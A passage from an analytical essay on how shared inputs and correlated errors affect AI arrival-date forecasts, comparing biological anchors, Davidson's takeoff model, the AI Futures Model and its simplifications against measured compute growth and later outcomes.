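Disagreement among forecasters can still sometimes be a good guide to uncertainty. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) finds that its reliability depends on how stable the forecasting environment is and how far ahead the forecasts look. Forecasts of advanced AI look far ahead in an unstable environment, so disagreement among them is a less reliable guide. In these economic studies, the shared error comes from shocks that nobody could have predicted. For AI, such a shock might be a war that cuts off the supply of chips. A faulty brain estimate differs in that someone could find and correct it today, but neither kind of error shows up in the spread of forecasts.

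Readers can partly get round the problem by looking at the range each modeller gives. If the modellers have been honest about their uncertainty in the shared input, each will report a standard deviation of about 1.12 orders of magnitude in this example, close to the true 1.02 for the average. A single model's range is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty in the average than the closeness of the five central estimates. Combining the five ranges as if they were independent would cut the standard deviation to 0.5, about half the true value.

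Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show the effect on a large scale in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 language models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and recorded the errors in orders of magnitude. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions with known solutions, which let them measure the error the models shared. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the results are not a guide to what leading systems can do.

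When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around a central value that was usually wrong. Across all questions, the errors of two answers from one model had a median correlation of 0.906. By the formula, 30 answers with that correlation are worth 1.10 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers centred on the truth would have reduced it by 74–79%.

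Fortuna and Bertalanič also let teams of five copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The spread within teams fell by 93%, and for most models at least three of the five copies ended up giving the same number on half or more of the questions. The shared part of the error stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude. The closer agreement was therefore not a sign of accuracy, because nearly all of the error remained.

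### When a shared input causes no shared error

All of this concerns shared errors, and a shared input doesn't always produce one. For small errors,

error in the date ≈ sensitivity of the date to the input × error in the input

The harm from sharing an input depends on the input's error and on how strongly each model responds to it. If two models respond in opposite directions, a single wrong input will push their forecast dates apart.

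Sharing an input does little harm, however many people use it, if the input is much more accurate than the rest of the model. If the shared error in the earlier example were 0.1 orders of magnitude instead of 1, with private errors still at 0.5, the correlation would drop from 0.8 to 0.04 and the five models would be worth 4.3 independent ones.

Other inputs may be wrong without mattering much. If effective compute has to grow by ten orders of magnitude and roughly triples each year, the wait is 21 years. Replacing Cotra's 32% annual growth in computation per dollar with *GATE*'s 27.5% moves the date by about eight months. Two models that both used the wrong rate would share an error, but other errors would be much larger.

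An input can also cancel out of the calculation, which is harder to spot because the model may give it a prominent place. Suppose a modeller measures AI's ability by its time horizon, which has been growing by d doublings a year, and D doublings remain before the target. Effective compute has been growing by g orders of magnitude a year. Each order of magnitude has therefore come with d/g doublings of the time horizon. Extrapolating that relationship to the target puts the training requirement this far above today's effective compute:

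D ÷ (d/g) = Dg/d orders of magnitude

Effective compute covers g of these each year, so the wait is

(Dg/d) ÷ g = D/d years

The growth rate g cancels out. Suppose ten doublings remain and two happen each year. A modeller who thinks effective compute grows tenfold a year will put the requirement five orders of magnitude away, while one who thinks it grows by half an order of magnitude a year will put it two and a half away. Their requirements differ more than 300-fold, but both modellers get a wait of five years.

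The AI Futures Model sets its requirement roughly by extrapolating a trend. Biological anchors bases its requirement on the brain, so it doesn't change with the growth rate g. If both used the same published growth rate and it was wrong, Cotra's dates would be distorted, but the error would largely cancel out of the AI Futures Project's dates. This cancellation also reduces one doubt about the August 2026 update, in which Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods that relied on a single projection of effective compute. To the extent that all three requirements came from extrapolated trends, an error in the projection's steady growth rate would have had little effect on the dates.

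The rate comes back as soon as growth changes. Let g be the sum of c, the growth in physical computation, and a, the growth from algorithmic progress, and suppose that c halves from today while a carries on. The requirement is still Dg/d away, but effective compute now grows by only c/2 + a each year:

wait = (D/d) × (c + a) / (c/2 + a)

If physical computation grows fourfold a year before the slowdown, the five-year wait becomes 8.6 years when algorithms improve by 1.3x a year, 7.2 years at 2.5x and 6.2 years at 10x. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress made no difference under steady growth, but here it changes the date by more than two years. The rate also matters once AI begins to speed up its own development, as in the full AI Futures Model, so the cancellation there is only partial.

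If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computation, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the wait instead doubles to ten years whatever the value of a. Whether an input matters at all can therefore depend on a modelling choice.

D/d remains in all these formulas, so an error in METR's doubling time still affects every model that extrapolates the trend. Modellers who switched from brain comparisons to METR's time horizons have made their forecast dates more dependent on one organization's measurements and, at least while growth is steady, less dependent on the disputed figures for algorithmic progress.

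### When separate inputs are wrong together

Errors can also be related when no one has copied anything. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) analyses AI forecasters who each combine public evidence with evidence of their own. Let w be the weight they put on the public evidence, and let q be the correlation between the errors in their private evidence. If the two kinds of evidence are equally error-prone, the correlation between two forecasts is

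r = [w² + (1 − w)²q] / [w² + (1 − w)²]

Suppose the forecasters cut the weight on public evidence to 0.2. If their private errors are unrelated, the correlation between their forecast errors (r) falls to 0.06, and five forecasts are worth about four independent ones. But if the private errors have a correlation (q) of 0.5, r is still 0.53, and the five forecasts are worth about 1.6 independent ones. With no public evidence, r equals q. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, private errors can be correlated because the forecasters all run on the same language model.

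People working in the same field at the same time have a similar problem because they are missing the same information. Nobody in 2020 had seen how far the training methods of 2025 could take a language model, so even modellers who had each collected their own data would still have had to guess from the same history. Today, outsiders cannot see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, whichever forecasting model they build.

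In the language-model experiment, answers from different models, many of them from different developers, also had correlated errors. The correlation was 0.591, so the answers are worth at most about 1.7 independent ones, however many models are combined. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but after removing that tendency, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify the cause. Either similar training text or misleading questions would produce this pattern. Mistakes in the answer key explain at most a small part of it, since dropping the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

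Forecasts also become linked when forecasters talk to each other. In Fernandes's example, three experts start with estimates of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. The expert who said 5 talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. Each expert then reports the average of their own estimate and those they heard. The reports are 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.33. The expert who talked to both others now has four ninths of the influence on the average instead of a third, but readers can't tell this from the three reports. Fernandes finds that accuracy suffers least in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and, among sparsely connected groups, most in a star, where one expert is at the centre.

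That result suggests that, in AI forecasting, it matters whose work the modellers read. If they all read one another, their forecasts will converge, but each person's information still counts equally in the average. The main loss is that the spread of forecasts stops being informative. If everyone reads METR or Epoch AI and few read each other, the average leans towards those organisations' estimates. The second case looks closer to what happens, though some of that lean is justified because good measurements deserve more weight than guesses.

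### Drawing a shared input once

Engineers who calculate the risk of accidents met this problem decades ago. A nuclear plant may have several pumps of the same type, and analysts usually estimate the failure rate of all of them from one pool of data. If the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this the "state-of-knowledge correlation" in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty, and credits a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan with describing it. The remedy in Monte Carlo sampling is to draw the failure rate once per run and use that value for every pump whose estimate came from the same data.

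Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, give a small example from NASA in which a system fails only if two similar parts both fail. Each part's failure probability is uncertain, with a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.016. If the computer draws the two probabilities separately, the average chance that both parts fail is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.010. If it draws one value x and uses it for both, the average chance is the average of x², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance, or 0.026, so the risk is 2.6 times as high although neither part has become less reliable.

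The same correction applies within a single forecasting model that uses one uncertain figure in several places. In a Monte Carlo run of *GATE*, for example, a high draw for the brain's computing power should raise both the cost of running AI and the training requirement.

For a group of models, the analyst would run them all together. In each run, the analyst draws one value for every shared input, such as the training requirement or METR's doubling time, and uses it in every model that takes that input. The analyst then draws each model's private inputs separately and records the dates all the models produce. If two models have refitted the same data, the analyst can draw one possible measurement error and refit both models to the altered data. After several thousand runs, the analyst can calculate how strongly each pair of models' dates is correlated and use the formula to find the effective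 number. Because every draw goes through the models' own equations, shared inputs whose effects cancel or are small produce little correlation, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which shared inputs are harmful.

Separate and joint simulations can give very different chances that all the models are wrong at once. For the five models with a shared error of 1 order of magnitude and private errors of 0.5, the chance that all five overestimate the requirement more than tenfold is about 1 in 4,500 when they are simulated separately and 1 in 15 when they are simulated jointly.

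The NRC says that how much the correlation matters varies from case to case, and that including it is often easier than working out whether it matters. Including it in AI forecasts would take some extra work, because the models use different milestones and their requirements assume algorithms from different years. The analyst would have to convert each draw before passing it on, or the simulation would introduce errors like the one that *GATE* may have made with Cotra's 2020 figures.

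Joint sampling also depends on someone having traced the inputs and given each a realistic distribution. If the shared distribution for the training requirement is too narrow, the simulation will understate the common error. In its guidance, the NRC distinguishes correlation in analysts' knowledge from common-cause failures, where one event disables several parts at once, and warns that allowing for one doesn't allow for the other. Likewise, a forecaster would have to add a war over chip supplies as a separate event. Ignorance that all the modellers share isn't in anyone's list of inputs, so the analyst can only add an extra common error and choose its size by judgement.

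## What forecasts compared with outcomes show about shared error

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal an error they all share, which comparing them with one another can't. Nobody can score the forecast arrival dates yet, because AI that can do all cognitive work hasn't arrived. But Cotra and Davidson also had to assume how fast effective compute would grow, and both assumed a rate far below the one Epoch AI later measured. This is the clearest documented case of two connected forecasting models being wrong in the same direction.

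### The growth factors, part by part

Effective compute grows when developers spend more on chips, a dollar buys more computation, training runs last longer, or algorithms improve. Multiplying the yearly growth factors for these four gives the total yearly growth. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists Cotra's best guesses for the factors, and those for the Full Takeoff Model follow from its original settings. The measured factors come from Epoch AI, except the one for spending on chips, which is the measured total in Astral Codex Ten's review divided by the product of the other three.

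| Part | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Measured (with interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | Little above 1 | 1.35 (1.25 to 1.47) |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.25 to 1.3 | 3 (2 to 6) |
| Total | 2.3 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

Most of the error comes from the estimates for algorithms. Davidson's total is too low by a factor of 4.3, and the estimate for algorithms alone is too low by a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 57% of the error, with the rest split fairly evenly between longer training runs and cheaper computation. Algorithms account for about the same share of Cotra's error, but part of the remainder comes from spending.

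Published comparisons give different totals for forecast and measured growth. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x a year, against a measured 10.7x. John Crox, whose 2025 review supplied Alexander's comparison, puts the forecast at 2.5x and the measured growth at about 12x. The measured totals are close because both writers use 3x a year for algorithms and differ only on physical computation, where Alexander uses 3.6x and Crox about 4x.

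The difference between 3.6x and 2.5x is harder to explain. Both imply about 1.3x for algorithms, so the difference must come from physical computation, which grows roughly 2.8x in one case and 1.9x in the other. The most likely reason is that the two figures cover different periods. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra expected the cost of the most expensive training run to jump to $1 billion by 2025 and spending to grow much more slowly after that. An average that includes the jump would be higher. For the forecast as a whole, 2.5x fits better. Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute growing 2.5x a year would close it by 2050, near Cotra's published date, while growth of 3.6x a year would close it by 2042.

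Crox describes the measured growth as about five times faster than Davidson's, because 12 is about five times 2.5. For dates, the relevant ratio is between the logarithms of these numbers, which is 2.7, or 1.9 with Alexander's totals.

The measured 3x rate for algorithms is also an estimate. It comes from the 2024 language study, and MIRI's much higher figures for recent models suggest that it may be too low for the years since 2023. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 2x, is well above 1.3x, so Cotra's forecast was fairly clearly too low, though the size of the error is uncertain. The study's data start in 2012, so Cotra misjudged a trend that was already under way, which is a more avoidable mistake than failing to foresee a change.

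### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

Crox put new numbers into the interactive version of the Full Takeoff Model and recorded when it reached full automation of the economy.

| Training requirement | Davidson's growth rates | Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| About 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from a single run with Davidson's best-guess settings. The median date from Monte Carlo sampling is later, at 2045 in the model's technical guide, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, and 2043 in Davidson's report.

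The new growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward by eight. Together they bring it forward by less than the sum, because removing an order of magnitude from the requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster.

The model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research inputs, so the yearly rate of progress cannot be set directly. If inputs grow by a factor of x, algorithms improve by a factor of x^1.25. Davidson had inputs growing by 18% a year plus population growth. Crox raised this to 140% to match Epoch AI's figure of threefold yearly progress, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He also raised the yearly growth in the share of chips used for training from 55% to 150%, but left the growth of the world's total spending on chips unchanged because the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much.

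The training requirement depends much more on judgement. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, with 2022 algorithms as the baseline. Developers hadn't published the figures, so he guessed the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their prices. He then judged that such systems could automate 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. METR's tests of research engineering and interviews with AI researchers suggested that the share was above zero, but neither gave a percentage.

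Crox got from 2.5% to 100% using Davidson's estimate that six orders of magnitude separate AI that can automate 1% of tasks from AI that can automate them all. Davidson assigned four of the six to the range from 20% to 100%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he bases that part on rough comparisons, including how quickly AlphaGo crossed the range of human Go players and how much smaller chimpanzee and rat brains are than ours. He wouldn't have been surprised by a gap of one order of magnitude or of eight. The new requirement is therefore no longer Cotra's, but it still depends on Davidson's judgement, and now also on Crox's.

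Crox's headline forecast is about 2030, not late 2028. It is the mean of a range from 2026 to 2035. The 2026 scenario assumes a smaller gap and that 10% of research tasks can already be automated. The 2035 scenario assumes a larger gap, 1% of tasks automatable and much slower growth. He calculated the yearly growth for these scenarios in a spreadsheet. In the central scenario, he slowed the growth of computation because training runs would become too expensive, choosing the rates by hand to fit announced data centres.

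In the 2026 scenario, the most aggressive one, Crox expected AI to have more or less mastered FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, by about the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best score as 40% at that point and 94% by September 2026. The scenario was therefore about nine months early on this one benchmark.

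Nearly all the replacement growth figures came from Epoch AI, which had also coded the model. Crox used Epoch AI's rates for training computation, hardware and algorithms, and cited its research to support the 1.25 figure. Crox's result of 2030 therefore does little to confirm any other forecast built on Epoch AI's trends.

### How much one correction repairs

Alexander defends Cotra's biological anchors forecast. He thinks Cotra got most of the difficult parts right, including the rise in data centre spending and the idea that progress would follow effective compute. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone, he argues, would have brought the forecast very close to the outcome. He also sees this as evidence that such forecasts are not hopeless.

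For biological anchors, simple division mostly supports Alexander's account. Replacing 1.3x with 3x a year for algorithmic progress raises total growth from 2.5x to 5.8x a year, so effective compute crosses the twelve orders of magnitude by 2036 instead of 2050. Making the same replacement but starting from Alexander's total of 3.6x instead of 2.5x gives 2033. Correcting all four parts gives about 2032.

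The defence is weaker for Davidson's model. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's numbers move its forecast to 2030, but that is Crox's headline forecast, which also uses the lower training requirement. Changing only the growth rates moves it to late 2034. Nobody knows the right date yet, so it is unclear whether this change fixes the model. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update forecasts AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If that is right, a model corrected only for growth is probably still several years late, even allowing for the harder milestone of automating everything.

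The corrections also differ in quality. Epoch AI measured growth without reference to anyone's arrival date. Crox chose the 2.5% in early 2025, when many people already expected advanced AI soon, and a lower guess would have given a later date. A model with this many inputs can produce 2030 from several combinations of values, so getting a currently popular date is little evidence that a particular change was right. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts lists her reasons, which include a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence that scaling up deep learning would be enough, but not faster algorithms.

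To her credit, Cotra was candid about algorithmic progress, and she expected many readers to change her numbers. But a reader looking for the weakest figure could easily have picked her hardware-price forecasts instead, which, according to Hadshar, Cotra called the least robust in the report. Those forecasts turned out almost right, at 1.3x against 1.35x.

The warning about algorithms also had little effect on the model's output. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, who complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values for price trends and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecast. Anyone who took the output distribution from biological anchors got this narrow range without the caution about algorithms, which appeared only in the text.

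### Whether Davidson inherited the growth rate

Davidson knew Cotra's rates. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses them in a preliminary calculation, in which effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year and takes 11 years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson also thanks Cotra for feedback in the acknowledgements.

Davidson did not copy the rates into the finished model, however. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he says that one of his two major changes to the framework was to drop the assumption of steady exponential growth. In his model, progress in hardware and algorithms depends instead on research spending, which he forecast. His settings still have algorithms improving by about 1.25x a year at the start, almost the same as Cotra's 1.3x.

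The similarity could come from anchoring. Someone who has worked with 1.3x for months may find settings that produce 1.3x reasonable and settings that produce 3x suspicious. Or Davidson may have looked at the same limited record as Cotra and reached a similar view. The model's equations are consistent with both explanations, so the evidence shows only that Davidson chose a similar figure.

Davidson clearly inherited the training requirement from Cotra, taking Cotra's distribution and shifting it. In Crox's re-run, changing this requirement moved the date further than changing the growth rates did, so it may have caused more of the delay. But the evidence that it was wrong is much weaker, because that evidence depends on how much research AI could automate in 2024.

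### Forecasters who used neither model

If copying explained the whole error, people who never used Cotra's or Davidson's numbers should have missed in both directions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a test. About 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions, answered questions that correspond to some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar worked out the rates their median answers implied:

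- the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, which is growth of 1.18x a year
- spending on the largest training run doubles every 8.4 years, or 1.09x a year
- the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition halves every 1.6 years, or 1.54x a year

Multiplied together, these give growth of 2.0x a year, which is slower than Cotra's or Davidson's estimate. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI and about a 35% chance of it by 2070. The superforecasters themselves put that chance at 3.75%.

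The measured rate was 10.7x a year. Davidson's forecast was too low by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, Cotra's by about 0.67 and the superforecasters' by 0.73. The three forecasts are far closer to one another than to the measured rate.

This comparison is partly unfair to the superforecasters, because their rates for prices and spending run to 2050, and spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for that long. But their short-run forecasts were too low as well. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates showed that a developer had already spent more. Their figure for computation per dollar was also too low, partly because some of them started from outdated prices and so predicted that future chips would cost more than current ones.

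The spending question is a better test of independence than the algorithms question, because the algorithms question asked about improvement over AlexNet on ImageNet, the same measure that Hernandez and Brown had used and Cotra had started from. Cotra had published a spending forecast of $1 billion for 2025, so the superforecasters' $35 million didn't come from that forecast.

Models based on historical base rates gave even later dates. One by Davidson treats each past year of AI research as a failed trial and updates the chance of success accordingly. Another counts discoveries at least as important as the LSTM and extends the count in a straight line. A third uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past transformations. In Epoch AI's review, all three have medians after 2100, compared with 2052 for biological anchors, and the model that counts discoveries has a median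 after 3000. The three models reach a 10% chance of advanced AI between 2042 and 2060, compared with 2031 for biological anchors.

These medians can't be scored yet. They are later than Cotra's, so if hers was too late, they were too. I would not count that as the same error, because a model that makes little use of recent progress can't be said to underestimate its speed in the same sense. The medians do show that a forecast could avoid Cotra's inputs and still arrive at a late date.

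More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd scored predictions made over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought METR's 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

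Todd's comparison covers abilities and revenue, not effective compute, so it can't confirm the size of Cotra's error. Not every forecast was too low, since most people correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Still, a wrong figure for algorithmic progress in a 2020 report can't explain why superforecasters underestimated two companies' revenue in 2026.

A shared habit of caution would explain more of the shared error. Cotra started from a halving time of 16 months and lengthened it. Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor. Todd, whose forecasts were mostly too slow, had often settled halfway between the older trend in AI capabilities and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. All of them had evidence of rapid growth and discounted it. That is sensible when a trend is likely to fade,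 but if the trend continues, everyone who discounts it will err in the same direction, even if they copied no estimates.

Shared inputs probably account for only part of the error in Cotra's and Davidson's dates. If Davidson had estimated the training requirement from scratch, his model might have given an earlier date, but his growth rate would probably have been about as low. Replacing a copied figure with a modeller's own guess makes forecasts more independent only if the guess isn't biased in the same direction.

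Some forecasters avoided the error. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. They could see unreleased models and their own spending plans, though they also had commercial reasons for optimism. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so its timeline was slightly too fast.

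## What happens when recent models are simplified or given different inputs

Before outcomes are known, anyone can test how much a model's forecast date depends on an assumption by changing or removing the assumption and seeing how far the date moves. The AI Futures Model and its *AI 2027* predecessor have been tested this way more than most models, partly because the AI Futures Project publishes working versions and answers its critics.

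### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who had summarised the model and found it very complex, spent about 15 hours building and writing up a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives the two equations at its core. With the notation slightly simplified, they are:

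yearly change in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour and C is computation. Kwa supplies L and C as projections. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks and people work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human effort. When AI does half the tasks, effort on each of the others doubles, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. The exponent α reduces the benefit, because extra people working in parallel get in each other's way. With α at 0.2, a hundredfold increase in effort gives only 2.5 times as much research. The exponent ζ likewise reduces the benefit of extra computation, and β makes software harder to improve as it gets better.

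The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises from there. Raising automation from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which ranges from 4.5 to 67 under Kwa's assumptions.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of the year). A rough calculation without the simulation gives a similar date, late 2031. Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, so reaching 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. At that rate, reaching 99% takes 5.7 years. The simulation also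 includes slower growth in computation after 2029, diminishing returns, and AI's help with research, which partly offset one another.

Kwa's simple version leaves out much of the larger model, including METR's time horizon and the treatment of research taste as a separate skill. To be conservative, Kwa assumed that AI never automates quite all of the work, that extra progress on easy tasks can't make up for a lack of progress on hard ones, and that capabilities don't grow faster than exponentially. But Kwa also let labour and computation substitute for each other more freely, which brings the date forward.

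Kwa's date is one to three years later than the December model's 2029 or late 2030. The two milestones differ slightly, and Kwa's mostly conservative assumptions should produce a later date. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", which seems right for its central forecasts. Those forecasts may still be wrong, but they don't depend entirely on a theory of research taste or on a particular curve for the time horizon.

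The match is much weaker evidence about the inputs. Kwa describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. The compute projection agrees with Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and approximates the AI Futures Model's series after 2030. If AI companies build far fewer data centres than that series assumes, both models' forecasts will be too early, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

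METR's note gives a single starting rate for software efficiency, 5x a year, instead of a range. In the rough calculation above, changing 5x to 3x moves the date to early 2033, and changing it to 10x moves it to mid-2030. The note's sensitivity analysis finds large effects only for β and v. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034, and Kwa thinks that getting past 2036 would take both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation. Those results depend on the 5x rate. Kwa does name two key uncertainties, the measurement of algorithmic progress and the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks.

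Kwa's simplified model also keeps some of the larger model's structure. In both, automation follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and the same kind of law describes how software gets harder to improve. If real automation stalls at 90% because the last tasks are of a different kind, neither model will predict it.

Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but doubts this is feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. Better inputs may be easier to get, and Kwa suggests randomised trials, repeated over time, of how much AI speeds people up, as well as records of coding agents working on realistic tasks. Lifland thought the simple model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that a considered view should be less certain than the model's output.

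### Three kinds of evidence in one model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project kept its model but stopped relying on METR's time horizon alone to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two large weaknesses of that method: it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to the milestone, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. The project added two alternatives, one based on AI's uplift to coding and the other on the leading AI developer's revenue.

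In its simplest form, the uplift method calculates how long the current speed-up will take to grow to the speed-up at the milestone. Kokotajlo put these at 2x and 20x. The amount above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his figure of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model uses the current speed-up and its growth rate to work out when AI could do the whole range of coding tasks.

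The project fitted the leading developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo filled in the parameters for all three methods, and the dates came out nearly the same. The methods do use different facts:

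| Method | Main evidence | What the forecaster has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's timed tasks | The horizon an Automated Coder needs, and how the trend bends |
| Uplift | Surveys of Anthropic's staff, a METR study, a private estimate by Greenblatt | The true speed-up today, and how fast it is growing |
| Revenue | The leading developer's sales | Future revenue growth, and revenue at the milestone |

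An error in one of these kinds of evidence wouldn't directly distort the others, since a flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't raise a company's sales and enthusiastic answers to a staff survey wouldn't lengthen a time horizon. The sources still overlap somewhat, because METR's study supplies Kokotajlo's lower bound on uplift and Anthropic's experience informs both the uplift and revenue estimates.

The capabilities index connects the methods more closely. The AI Futures Project models it as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, scoring 161 in August and growing 15 points a year. Fitting revenue to the index is therefore equivalent to fitting it to effective compute. The index also affects the uplift estimate. Anthropic's surveys, taken at face value, implied that the excess speed-up doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey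 concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of the index.

An error in the index's steady pace would mostly cancel out of the dates, but an error in the projected change of pace would not. All three methods took that projection from the same model, so their matching dates were no evidence that it was right. By November, METR's estimate for Anthropic had made the projection look badly wrong.

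The methods also share Kokotajlo's own judgement, and the revenue method shows how it can affect a forecast. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters reasonably expected a slowdown and used a median of five to seven times a year. This lengthens the time needed for each further tenfold rise from 12 months to between 14 and 17. The horizon and uplift methods involve similar choices. Someone with a firm sense that automated coding is about two years away will find some values more natural than others, even without calculating what they imply.

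The forecasters acknowledge this risk of bias and tried not to look at the results while choosing. The only exception they report is that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo's dates don't have that problem, but avoiding the results doesn't remove a bias that existed before anyone ran the model.

Kokotajlo then added a fourth comparison. The project judged that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the pace were 60%. He called this another "interesting convergence" and moved his forecast one month earlier. This comparison adds less evidence than the other three because his own project wrote the scenario, and its grading includes AI's speed-up of software research, which the uplift method is also meant to measure.

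The three forecasters adjusted the model's results differently. Kokotajlo narrowed his distribution slightly. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Their final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, a range of more than two years, even though they used the same model and had the same public evidence. Some of the gap comes from adjustments outside the model, but who chose the parameters seems to have mattered more than which of the three kinds of evidence they used.

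The project came closer to changing an input in November, when it kept only the runs that matched METR's report. This moved the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier, to February 2027. Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, which made the dates later again because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly. One or two facts about the current pace of research therefore changed the dates more than switching between time horizon, uplift and revenue did for Kokotajlo.

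### Choices that outweigh the shared data

Both generations of the AI Futures Project's models use METR's time horizon, but their dates also depend heavily on how the forecaster assumes the trend will continue. In the December model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. METR's note reports that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa regards that sensitivity as a reason to drop time horizons, since they are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

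The effect is smaller with Kokotajlo's own settings. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, replacing his accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought the date forward to 2030. Two forecasters could use the same METR measurements and publish dates many years apart.

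The 21-year range also means that the match with Kwa's simple model depends on the larger model's settings. The two agree near the larger model's central settings, but if the AI Futures Project had chosen a growth factor that gave 2049, Kwa's 2032 would have seemed to strongly contradict it.

The earlier *AI 2027* model had a related problem, which drew heavy criticism in 2025. It assigned a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for n doublings is

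T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

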